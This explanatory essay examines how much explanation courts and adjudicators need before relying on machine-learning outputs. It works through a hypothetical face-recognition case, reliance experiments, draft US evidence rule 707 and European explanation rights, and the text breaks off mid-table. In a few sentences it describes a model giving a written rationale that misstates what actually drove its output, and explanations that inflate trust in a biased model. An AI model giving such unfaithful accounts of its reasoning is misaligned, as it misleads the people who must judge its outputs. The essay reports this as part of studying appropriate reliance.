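# How much explanation of a model's workings an adjudicator needs before relying on its output

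## What does it mean to trust a model's output to the right degree?

Judges, jurors and tribunal members increasingly have to act on the outputs of machine-learning models, computer programs that learn from large numbers of examples instead of following hand-written rules. A model may name the person in a photograph, estimate the chance that a defendant will reoffend, or flag a benefit claim as fraudulent. Even its developers often cannot say why it produced a particular output. Here, an adjudicator is a person who must decide a contested question and is not an expert on the model. Adjudicators need a way to decide how much weight an output deserves, and the usual proposal is that somebody should explain the output to them.

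In a hypothetical case, a man robs a shop at night, and a camera above the till records his face. A detective crops one frame from the video, brightens it and runs it through a face-matching system, which compares it with two million driving-licence photographs. The system ranks Martin Hale first, with a similarity score of 0.94. Hale says he was at home. The prosecutor, as proponent of the output, wants the jury to believe the match, while Hale's lawyer, the opponent, wants them to doubt it. One juror, who has never seen such a system, has to decide how much weight to give the match.

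### Four things the juror could hear

The prosecutor might start with a process description, which is an account of how people built the system and how it produced this output. An engineer from the vendor would testify that the system turns each face into a list of several hundred numbers. Training pushed the lists for photographs of the same person closer together and the lists for different people further apart, and the score measures how close Hale's list is to the robber's. The detective would explain what he did to the frame. If the vendor has attached a language model to the system, the model can also produce a written rationale, which is a model's own account, in words, of its reasons for an output. It might write that the jaw line and the ears correspond.

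A counterfactual explanation states which change in the input would have changed the output. To make one, an analyst alters the frame and runs the search again. She might report that without the brightening Hale's score would have dropped to 0.71 and another man would have headed the list. The juror then knows that the match depended on the brightening. A related method, feature attribution, scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output, often shown as a heat map over the photograph. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes several ways to compute such scores for text. Some delete, mask or replace one piece of the input at a time and record how much the output changes. Unlike a counterfactual, a heat map doesn't identify a change that would have been enough to lose the match.

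A mechanistic account describes to the juror how the model computed its output. A researcher traces the computation from pixels to score and identifies the internal components that contributed most to the score. In Hale's case, the researcher might find that most of the similarity score came from a group of units that respond to heavy spectacle frames, and little from the units that respond to the shape of the face.

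A track record is a system's measured performance on cases whose right answers the testers already know. Suppose the testers ran a validation study, which measures a system's error rate under stated conditions. They gave the system 100 night-time camera frames of people they could identify, and it ranked the right person first 80 times. That 80% success rate applies only to frames like those, and it doesn't show the juror why the system chose Hale.

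The witnesses can be wrong about how the model reached its output, whether or not the model is right about Hale. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the output. Sun separates faithfulness from plausibility (whether people find the explanation coherent and understandable) and from utility (whether it helps them with their task, such as deciding accurately). A jury could find a rationale about jaw lines sensible even though the model was matching spectacles.

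### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is an act. The juror relies on the match if she votes to convict based on it, however much or little she says she trusts the technology. This distinction is old in research on automation. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treated trust as an attitude that affects reliance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) similarly describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice.

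How much people trust a system is an unreliable guide to how much they use it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both and found that the correlation across people was on average quite low. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI systems, apparently because a machine is socially easier to ask. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found a moderate correlation of 0.43 between trust in a fact-checking system and use of its verdicts, which means that differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the differences in use. But their paper also reports negative correlations within each of its three experimental groups, which are hard to reconcile with the pooled figure, so that figure probably deserves little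 weight.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) shows that asking people how much they trust an AI's explanations can be a poor guide to how well they catch its errors. Participants judged from photographs whether the fat content of meals exceeded a given percentage, with advice from a simulated AI that was right three times in four. The explanations either listed the ingredients the AI had recognised or showed four plates that it counted as similar. People preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, but they caught the AI's errors better when they saw the similar plates.

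### Following more often and following at the right times

Calibrated reliance means that an adjudicator relies on each output to the degree that it is likely to be right. Over-reliance is following wrong outputs, and under-reliance is rejecting right ones.

In a hypothetical follow-up to the validation study, researchers show mock jurors all 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong, without revealing which are which. Jurors who get no explanation follow 56 of the right outputs and 12 of the wrong ones. Jurors who get an explanation with every output follow 64 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones. A juror decides correctly when she follows a right output or rejects a wrong one.

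| | No explanation | With explanation | Following everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed (of 80) | 56 (70%) | 64 (80%) | 80 (100%) |
| Wrong outputs followed (of 20) | 12 (60%) | 14 (70%) | 20 (100%) |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 64 | 70 | 80 |
| Sensitivity | 10 points | 10 points | 0 points |

With the explanation, jurors say yes more often but are no better at telling a good match from a bad one. Their sensitivity, which is the rate at which they follow right outputs minus the rate at which they follow wrong ones, is unchanged (last row). Correct decisions rise from 64 to 70, so a researcher who reported only that figure would conclude that the explanation had helped.

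The extra six correct decisions come entirely from the system's accuracy. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are right, and suppose the explanation raises the rate at which jurors follow the output by *d*, whether the output is right or wrong. The share of correct decisions then changes by *pd* − (1 − *p*)*d*, or (2*p* − 1)*d*. With *p* at 0.8 and *d* at 0.1, that is 0.06, the whole improvement in the table. The engineer could have had the same effect by speaking confidently. If the system were right only half the time, the same explanation would not change the share of correct decisions, and if the system were right 40% of the time, the jurors would lose two correct decisions in every hundred.

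Jurors who followed every output without looking would have scored 80, better than either group. The explained group rejected 22 outputs, and 16 of those were right. Rejecting outputs raises the score only when more of the rejected outputs are wrong than right. An explanation that helped might lead jurors to follow 76 of the right outputs and 8 of the wrong ones, which would give 88 correct decisions and a sensitivity of 55 points.

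Total accuracy is also a flawed measure for courts because it counts both kinds of mistake equally, whereas criminal law treats a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal. William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. Suppose that the match is the only evidence and that a wrongful conviction counts ten times as much as a wrongful acquittal. The errors of the jurors without an explanation then have a weighted total of 144 (12 wrongful convictions at ten each, plus 24 wrongful acquittals), while those of the jurors with one total 156. The explanation therefore raised accuracy but made the verdicts worse under this weighting, as it would under any weighting above four to one. At ten to one, the best policy would be never to convict on this match alone, because convicting on a match is better than acquitting only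 when the match is more than 91% likely to be right.

A real experiment produced figures close to the invented ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from a language model that was right about 75% of the listings. Some participants saw only the model's overall verdict. Others also saw the verdicts it had reached from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, with a written explanation for each. The second group made correct decisions 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for the first. They followed right advice more often (77.4% versus 67.8%), but they also followed wrong advice more often (64.6% versus 56.2%). Sensitivity, the gap between how often people followed right and wrong advice, was therefore about 13 points in the second group and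 12 in the first. Accepting every verdict would have given 75% correct decisions. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the model was equally accurate whether or not its photograph and specification verdicts agreed, but people still treated agreement as a reason to follow its advice. Each participant saw only about four listings on which the model was wrong, so the study could have missed a small improvement in spotting errors, but nothing in the data suggests a large one.

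### How researchers measure reliance

Several groups have tried to separate a person's willingness to follow an AI from her ability to follow it at the right times. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define a person's reliance level as the probability that she goes with the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own. They compare her with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and uses it perfectly. They divide her shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. To count as useful, a partnership must at least match the score from always going with the better of the two, human or AI, which is at least 80 in the face-matching example. Guo and colleagues also object to grading reliance purely by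 whether each output turned out right, since that treats a near toss-up and a glaring mistake as the same error. Even a juror with perfectly calibrated reliance will sometimes follow a wrong output.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and the likelihood of rearrest. When people's own first judgment conflicted with the AI's, they adopted its advice 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. They showed some ability to tell right advice from wrong, though not much, and they often rejected advice that was right. In one dataset, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, barely better than chance. Those people would have done better by following the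 AI more, even without getting better at spotting its errors, so an explanation that only raises reliance can sometimes help. But a plain statement of the system's accuracy might help as much, and greater reliance does not show that people understand the system.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how experimenters have measured whether people rely on AI appropriately. It covers 22 studies, selected from 729 search results, that used some objective measure of this. Even among these, the most common measure was the accuracy of final decisions, which 16 studies reported. Eight measured how often people agreed with the AI, and eight measured how often people changed their minds after seeing its advice. In the example above, measuring agreement would make the explanation look more useful than it was, because the jurors who got one followed 78 outputs and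 the others followed 68. Thirteen studies measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance, and a study that reports one without the other cannot show whether sensitivity changed.

Raees and Papangelis also point out that people can agree with a system without relying on it. A juror does this if she decides from the frame that the robber is Hale and only then hears of the match. An experimenter can rule out such cases by collecting an answer before showing the AI's advice, as 20 of the 22 studies did. Ten studies measured how often people who started out wrong switched to right advice, and nine measured how often people who started out right held firm against wrong advice. This method works in a mock trial, but a court could not use it to check its own jury, because real jurors do not write down a provisional verdict before the forensic evidence arrives.

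Twenty of the 22 studies recruited laypeople or crowd workers. Raees and Papangelis count that as a weakness, because the tasks often had little to do with the participants' lives. It is less of a weakness when the question is what jurors can do with an explanation, since jurors are laypeople too, although a crowd worker paid a few pounds to judge listings is under none of the pressure of a criminal trial.

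Satisfaction is the easiest thing to measure and perhaps the most misleading. In a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, 208 participants decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants who read an explanation of the verdict rated it 3.9 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 3.3 in the group that got only a restatement of the verdict and its certainty, but sensitivity was 37 points in both groups. Explanations of why the system was uncertain were rated 3.8, and sensitivity in that group was 39 points, too small a difference to mean anything. Participants could also open the documents behind each verdict, and nearly all did, so the explanations may have had little to add.

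To show that an explanation helped adjudicators tell right outputs from wrong ones, an experiment must report how often they followed each type of output, with and without the explanation. Trust scores, satisfaction ratings and total accuracy can all rise even if adjudicators get no better at telling the two apart.

### The model's confidence and the juror's

The 0.94 beside Hale's name measures how close two lists of numbers are, but it can be misread as a 94% chance that Hale robbed the shop. Some models do state their confidence as a probability, and researchers call such a model calibrated if the answers it gives with 90% confidence turn out right nine times in ten. Calibration is a property of the model and doesn't ensure that the juror gives its outputs the weight they deserve. A juror can also give the right weight to the outputs of a poorly calibrated model.

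A model's accuracy does not show how well calibrated it is. Among the fifteen language models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the most accurate, at 82.7%, was not the best calibrated, and five did worse on the test's combined score for confidence and correctness than a guesser that knew its own chance of being right. Even good calibration does not identify which answers are wrong. If a face-matching system attached "80%" to each of the 100 test frames and was right on 80, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the juror would not know which 20 were wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the same distinction between knowing the average error rate and knowing which answers are the errors. According to the paper, a model that cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would have to withhold more than half of its correct ones.

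Even when a model's internal confidence in an answer is low, the person reading the answer may not be able to tell. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers and explanations from language models that are now several generations old, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer in about 75% to 78% of pairs. The readers' confidence was higher for the right answer in about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the wording of the explanation matched the model's internal confidence ("I am not sure that..."), readers judged better which answers to doubt. They still did not choose more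 correct answers themselves on the multiple-choice questions, since knowing that an answer is doubtful does not supply a better one. A juror does not need a better answer to act on her doubt, because she can acquit Hale without naming the real robber.

### Who supplies the explanation

In nearly all such experiments, the researchers write or generate the explanations and have no stake in whether a participant says yes. A trial is adversarial, so whoever supplies the explanation has interests opposed to those of whoever receives or contests it. The prosecutor can commission all four kinds of explanation and call only the witnesses who help her. She might present the system's track record on passport photographs, where it does well, and leave out its record on night-time frames. An analyst could run many counterfactuals, and she might present only those in which Hale stays at the top of the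 list.

She benefits when jurors follow this output more often, and the defence benefits when they follow it less. The juror needs sensitivity, but neither side gains from it as such. An explanation like the one in the table, which moves everybody ten points towards yes, helps the proponent, and a vague warning that algorithms make mistakes, which moves everybody ten points towards no, helps the opponent just as much. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed its bias. Those participants had no opposing lawyer to help them. Hale's lawyer can cross-examine the engineer about the detective's brightening of the frame, and a draft US evidence rule would have the judge test some machine outputs for reliability before a jury hears them. But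 to show that the unbrightened frame points to somebody else, the defence has to run the search again on a system that belongs to the vendor.

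## What explanations do courts and regulators ask for?

US federal judges have screened scientific testimony for reliability since 1993, when the Supreme Court decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. The Court told judges to examine an expert's method rather than her conclusion. It suggested considering whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, whether standards exist for applying it, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. These criteria, known as the Daubert factors, are a guide, and a judge can weigh each one as the case requires.

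Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern what a federal jury may hear, now contains a version of the test. The party who calls an expert must show the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. Most state courts use a similar rule, but some, such as New York's, mainly ask whether the method is generally accepted.

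Testing and error rates provide a track record. Showing standards and reliable application requires a process description, which in Hale's case would cover what the detective did to the frame and whether the vendor recommends it. Rule 702 doesn't require a mechanistic account. If trials show that a drug lowers blood pressure, a doctor can testify that it does, even if nobody knows how it works. But she can't just assert it. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so.

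### Outputs that come without an expert

If the vendor's engineer testifies against Hale, Rule 702 applies to his testimony. But if the prosecutor calls only the detective, who uploaded the frame and read out the name at the top of the list, it is unclear whether Rule 702 applies to the match at all, because the detective offers no expert opinion of his own. Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, describes this gap in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). He gives facial recognition as an example, with a witness who merely "pressed the button". He adds that the rule against hearsay probably won't help either, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

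The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee voted eight to one in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The draft, released for comment in August 2025, would apply Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert, if Rule 702 would cover the same evidence given as a witness's opinion. It would exempt simple scientific instruments.

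The draft had two public hearings and, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), more than 70 written comments. Of the 59 that arrived by the February 2026 deadline, 3 supported the rule as drafted, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. On 7 May 2026 the committee discussed a revised version and decided not to advance it, because members first wanted to hear from technical experts and practising lawyers.

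### How the May 2026 draft works

The revised draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of everything machine-generated, drops the exception for simple instruments and requires the proponent to give the other side fair notice. A new paragraph ordinarily requires the proponent to provide an expert to explain how the system "reliably produced the evidence", but allows the judge to rely on other proof in exceptional circumstances.

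This was one of three versions. A stricter version always required an expert to establish reliability to the judge. The strictest also required an expert at trial, where the opponent could cross-examine the expert, and under it Rule 707 would have added almost nothing to Rule 702. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, argued that unbiased validation studies can sometimes establish reliability without an expert, and that this may become more common as the technology develops.

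It is not obvious what the expert has to explain. An account of how the system "reliably produced the evidence" could be a process description, such as the engineer's testimony about training, or a mechanistic account of how this frame led to Hale's name. The committee's note to the draft, meant to guide judges, gives some support to each reading. The committee wrote that an AI process can develop so that nobody can explain how it reached a result, "because the machine has developed the ability to program itself". In that case, it wrote, a judge should usually find that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable.

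Taken alone, that passage would exclude most modern systems. It also describes machine learning loosely. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside a face-matching network, but the network doesn't write its own program. The committee said unexplainable results happen "sometimes", but they are normal for neural networks.

The note then provides a broad exception. The proponent can overcome the problem by having an expert explain how the developers trained the system and by showing, for example with validation studies, that its error rate is low. A description of the training process and evidence of past accuracy can therefore substitute for an explanation of the model's internal workings. If the committee adopted this draft, proponents would probably use this exception for most neural networks.

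Elsewhere in the note, the committee accepted that convincing validation tests might occasionally replace the expert too. A party offering output from an unexplainable system without an expert would need both concessions. The committee didn't settle in the draft whether a judge could grant both, but in the passage on unexplainable systems it assumed that an expert would be there to describe the training.

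The draft also sets no figure for a low error rate. The system in Hale's case names the wrong person in one night-time frame out of five. Two judges could apply the draft correctly and still disagree, one calling that rate low for a machine searching two million photographs and the other calling it far too high for a criminal trial.

The note is more useful where it lists what a judge should consider. Two items would matter a good deal to Hale:

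- **Similar conditions.** The judge should ask whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances close enough to those of the case. A prosecutor who offered only the system's results on passport photographs would have trouble here.
- **Access for the other side.** The judge should ask whether independent evaluators have tested the system and whether they and the opponent can use it, for instance under a research licence. With access, Hale's lawyer could run the unbrightened frame himself.

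The judge should also consider whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the opponent has learned enough about how and why the process works. The draft does not mention counterfactual explanations, but an opponent with access to the system could produce them.

Rule 707 could require a good deal of explanation, but all of it is for the judge, and jurors could be left with only the score and a warning. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who advised the committee, took the word "provide" to mean that an expert need not always testify, since parties already offer some experts' conclusions to judges by affidavit. Once the judge had admitted the match, the prosecutor could present it to the jury without a witness who understood it. The committee acknowledged that the opponent's inability to cross-examine would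 be a concern and suggested that judges consider warning jurors that machine-generated evidence is subject to error.

### The argument over the rule

Lawyers disagree about whether there is a problem to solve. Elizabeth Shapiro, for the Department of Justice, told the committee that parties were not yet offering AI evidence without experts, that judges could already insist on an expert, and that the department would prefer no Rule 707. Her department prosecutes federal crimes, so its lawyers would often have to meet the new requirements. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, replied that defenders were already seeing this evidence. She distinguished two uses of Cellebrite, a tool that copies the contents of phones. A plain copy may need no expert, but if investigators feed the copy to an AI tool that infers who is connected to whom, the result is the kind of opinion an expert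 would normally give.

The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association agreed with Owens that it is happening now, especially in criminal cases. Reported rulings are a poor way to check this, because courts usually don't rule on an output that nobody challenges. Owens and her colleagues are in a position to see such outputs, so their reports deserve some weight, though they also have clients to protect.

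The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL, 2026) urged the committee to pause before adopting the rule as first published. Some commenters feared that a rule about evidence without experts would encourage parties not to call them. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this" (quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). She seems to be right about the present law, but a rule could still make the practice more respectable. The new presumption in favour of an expert reduces that risk.

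The first draft's breadth drew the most criticism. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) pointed out that a computer printout is literally machine-generated evidence. Roth proposed "computer-generated conclusions" instead. The committee chose "artificial intelligence" and took its definition from a 2020 statute, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Shapiro objected that many tools courts see every day mix AI with other software, and that her department uses a different definition.

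Others thought Rule 702 was the wrong model. In testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) collected for its January hearing, one witness complained that judges would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into a world of models and algorithms. The complaint has some force, because the "principles and methods" of a human expert are the ones she describes. For a neural network, the phrase could refer to the training procedure, which engineers can describe, or to the computation the network learned, which they mostly cannot. But experts often rely on AI outputs, and Capra warned that under separate standards their testimony would have to pass two different tests.

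For the autumn meeting, the committee planned one panel of AI experts and another of trial lawyers. It paired Rule 707, which covers the reliability of acknowledged AI output, with a draft Rule 901(c) on whether an item is genuine or a deepfake (a fabricated recording or image that looks real). Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* described the October 2026 symposium as a chance to evaluate whether either rule was needed. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported on 16 October that OpenAI and Meta had warned that deepfakes could challenge US courts, although only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had encountered a dispute over one.

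Rule 707 remains a draft. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says the judiciary's wider effort on AI has stalled. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. Until one does, a judge who wants an expert to explain Hale's match has to find the authority in the existing rules.

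### Secret scores and due process

The Federal Rules of Evidence don't apply to sentencing or to a school district's decisions about whom to dismiss. People who object to a model's output in those settings have relied on due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure.

Prosecutors in Wisconsin linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting, which he denied, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the judge received a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending from an interview and a criminal record. It rated Loomis as high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge their accuracy, because the company that made COMPAS treated the weight it gave each factor as a trade secret.

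In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected Eric Loomis's challenge to the use of a COMPAS risk score at his sentencing. Loomis had the company's guide to the program, and he could check his own answers and the public records that went into the score. The court thought that was enough, provided that a score did not determine the sentence. It also required future reports to include written warnings to judges that the company keeps the program's weights secret, that the scores describe groups of offenders and not the individual, that some studies have questioned how the scores classify minority offenders, and, if still true, that nobody has validated the program on Wisconsin's population.

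These warnings mostly identify which explanations the judge lacks, not how far she should discount a high score. A judge who learns that a tool has no local validation study may not know whether to ignore the score or reduce its weight slightly. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. At oral argument the justices had repeatedly asked how it worked, and the lawyers had few answers.

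Teachers in Houston had more success with their legal challenge a year later. Their school district scored them with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that estimates how much each teacher adds to pupils' test results, and used low scores as grounds for dismissal. The district did not check the scores, though it conceded that anything from a data-entry mistake to a fault in the code could make one wrong. It also declined to correct errors promptly, because changing one teacher's score could change everyone else's. The teachers' expert testified, without rebuttal, that teachers could not challenge a score without the company's equations, source code and assumptions.

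In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal magistrate judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. He did not order SAS to reveal anything. He reasoned that if the program had to stay secret, the remedy was to stop the district from using it to dismiss people. In a settlement that autumn, the district agreed not to use such scores for dismissals while teachers could not verify them.

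The Wisconsin court found it sufficient that Loomis could check the information used to calculate his score, but the Houston judge wanted teachers to be able to check the scores themselves. To check a score, a teacher has to recompute it, which requires a description of the process complete enough for someone else to follow it and get the same number. The judge didn't ask how often EVAAS was right about who teaches well, and a teacher could recompute her score exactly without learning whether it measured her teaching. The Houston decision is also weaker authority than *Loomis* because it came from a trial court before any trial, and the case ended in a settlement.

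### Meaningful information in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, lets a person subject to a fully automated decision with serious consequences demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about what that phrase meant, and the EU Court of Justice ruled on its meaning on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

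A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract worth ten euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had determined, using an automated assessment, that she could not afford it. She asked how the agency had reached that result. An Austrian court ruled that the agency's reply was insufficient, and the court responsible for enforcing that ruling asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what a sufficient reply would contain.

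The Court of Justice held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result, in a form she could understand. Giving her an algorithm or another complex formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step. But it could be enough to give her a counterfactual explanation, which tells her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. In a made-up example, the agency might write that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of eight months. She could then show that she had actually lived there for three years.

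Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court held that a company can't refuse outright to disclose information on that ground. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's and decides how much she may see. An adjudicator may therefore see more of the process than the person contesting the decision, and may have to judge the importance of the additional information without her help.

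Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. It covers decisions that organisations base on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit, welfare and policing. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision process and the main elements of the decision from the organisation that used the system. A welfare office could arguably comply without explaining why its model flagged her claim, by writing that the model flagged it, that an official then reviewed it, and that undeclared income was the main reason for refusal.

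Under the Act, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. However, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 delays the chapter on high-risk systems, until December 2027 for the uses that Article 86 covers. That chapter contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so it is debatable how far anyone can use Article 86 before then. It also requires developers to give accuracy figures to the organisations that use their systems, but Article 86 does not expressly entitle the affected person to see them.

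### The demands side by side

US evidence law tends to focus on track records, and European law on reasons and counterfactuals. The difference makes sense because a judge screening a forensic method wants to know how often it goes wrong across many cases, while a customer who has lost a phone contract wants to know which fact about herself to dispute. She can't learn that from an error rate. A tribunal member hearing her appeal needs some of both kinds of information. None of these laws requires anyone to show that an explanation helps its recipient tell a right output from a wrong one.

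| | Process description | Counterfactual explanation | Mechanistic account | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 702 and the Daubert factors | Yes: the method, its standards and how the expert applied it | No | No | Yes: testing and error rate |
| Rule 707 (May 2026 draft) | Yes, ordinarily from an expert | No, but an opponent with access could make one | Unclear; training evidence and a low error rate can replace it | Yes, above all when nobody can explain the system |
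| *Loomis* (2016) | Partly: the inputs, and a warning that the weights are secret | No | No | Only a warning if there is no local validation study |
| Houston teachers (2017) | Yes: enough to verify a score | No | No | No |
| C-203/22 (2025) | Yes: the procedure and principles actually applied, in plain terms | Not required, but may be enough | No; a bare formula is not enough | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not mentioned | No | No |

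## Do explanations in general help people tell right outputs from wrong ones?

On average, explanations help very little. In dozens of experiments, some people saw only a model's answers while others also saw explanations, and both groups usually made about the same number of correct decisions. The clearest exceptions are tasks where an explanation lets people check the answer themselves.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) reports an influential early experiment with a similar result. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. Advice from a model about as accurate as the participants improved their decisions, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. The models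 were primitive by today's standards, so the result is now mainly of historical interest, but newer experiments have often found the same thing.

### Pooling the experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Because the experiments score people on different scales, analysts convert each result to a common scale, usually Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

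Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, pooled 11 comparisons of people who saw a model's answer and an explanation with people who saw only the answer. The comparisons included 999 observations in all. Adding an explanation had an average effect of 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30, which is consistent with a modest benefit, no effect, or slight harm.

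Four years later, Haag (2026) made the same comparison with much more data, from 7,706 participants, in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. It estimated the effect at 0.09, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. In a loan experiment described below, individual accuracy had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 would equal about one extra correct decision in every hundred.

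Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or researchers dropping participants after the fact. The effect was 0.28 in the high-risk studies and 0.05 in the low-risk ones, too small to distinguish from zero. He found no significant difference between kinds of explanation. Getting any AI help mattered far more than getting an explanation, and people with both a model's answer and an explanation outperformed unaided people by 0.52.

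Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, compared people working with an AI system against whichever of the two did better alone. Across 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, the combination did worse on average, by an effect size of 0.23. The shortfall was 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without, which is no real difference. This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, because it mostly compares different experiments, which also differed in their tasks and models.

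People and an AI system together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the system, but worse than the system alone when the system was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments on fake hotel reviews and photographs of birds. The system was right 73% of the time in both. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the system's help, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule the system.

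The same three researchers have since published a result that looks more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. AI help improved people's performance over working alone by more in experiments where the AI system explained its output (*p* = 0.002). But explanations would produce the same gain if they only made people more willing to follow a good model. The researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory, and they tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments with explanations may also have differed from the others in other ways.

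These analyses all pool measures of performance, such as accuracy, rather than sensitivity, so they can't show whether people got better at spotting errors. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, written explanations alone raised correct decisions by about two percentage points, again because people followed the advice more often. Across all groups, people rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. Since most of the advice was right, about two-thirds of their rejections were mistakes.

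### Explanations that people could question

Perhaps people need to be able to ask questions, as a lawyer can with a witness. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people, who each decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants gave their own answer, then saw advice from a model that was right 70% of the time, and could change their answer.

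One group got no explanation. Another could use a dashboard with five explanation tools, which showed, for example, which facts about the applicant mattered most and what would have changed the result. Three more groups used the same tools through a chatbot. The first chatbot offered a menu of questions, the second also steered people back to the reasons behind their first answer, and the third used GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to answer whatever people typed.

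He and colleagues report how often each group agreed with the model and how often the group was correct. Those two figures are enough to calculate *r*, the share of right advice that people followed, and *w*, the share of wrong advice they followed, because agreement is 0.7*r* + 0.3*w* and accuracy is 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *w*).

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Sensitivity | Correct decisions |
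|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 76% | 70% | 6 points | 62% |
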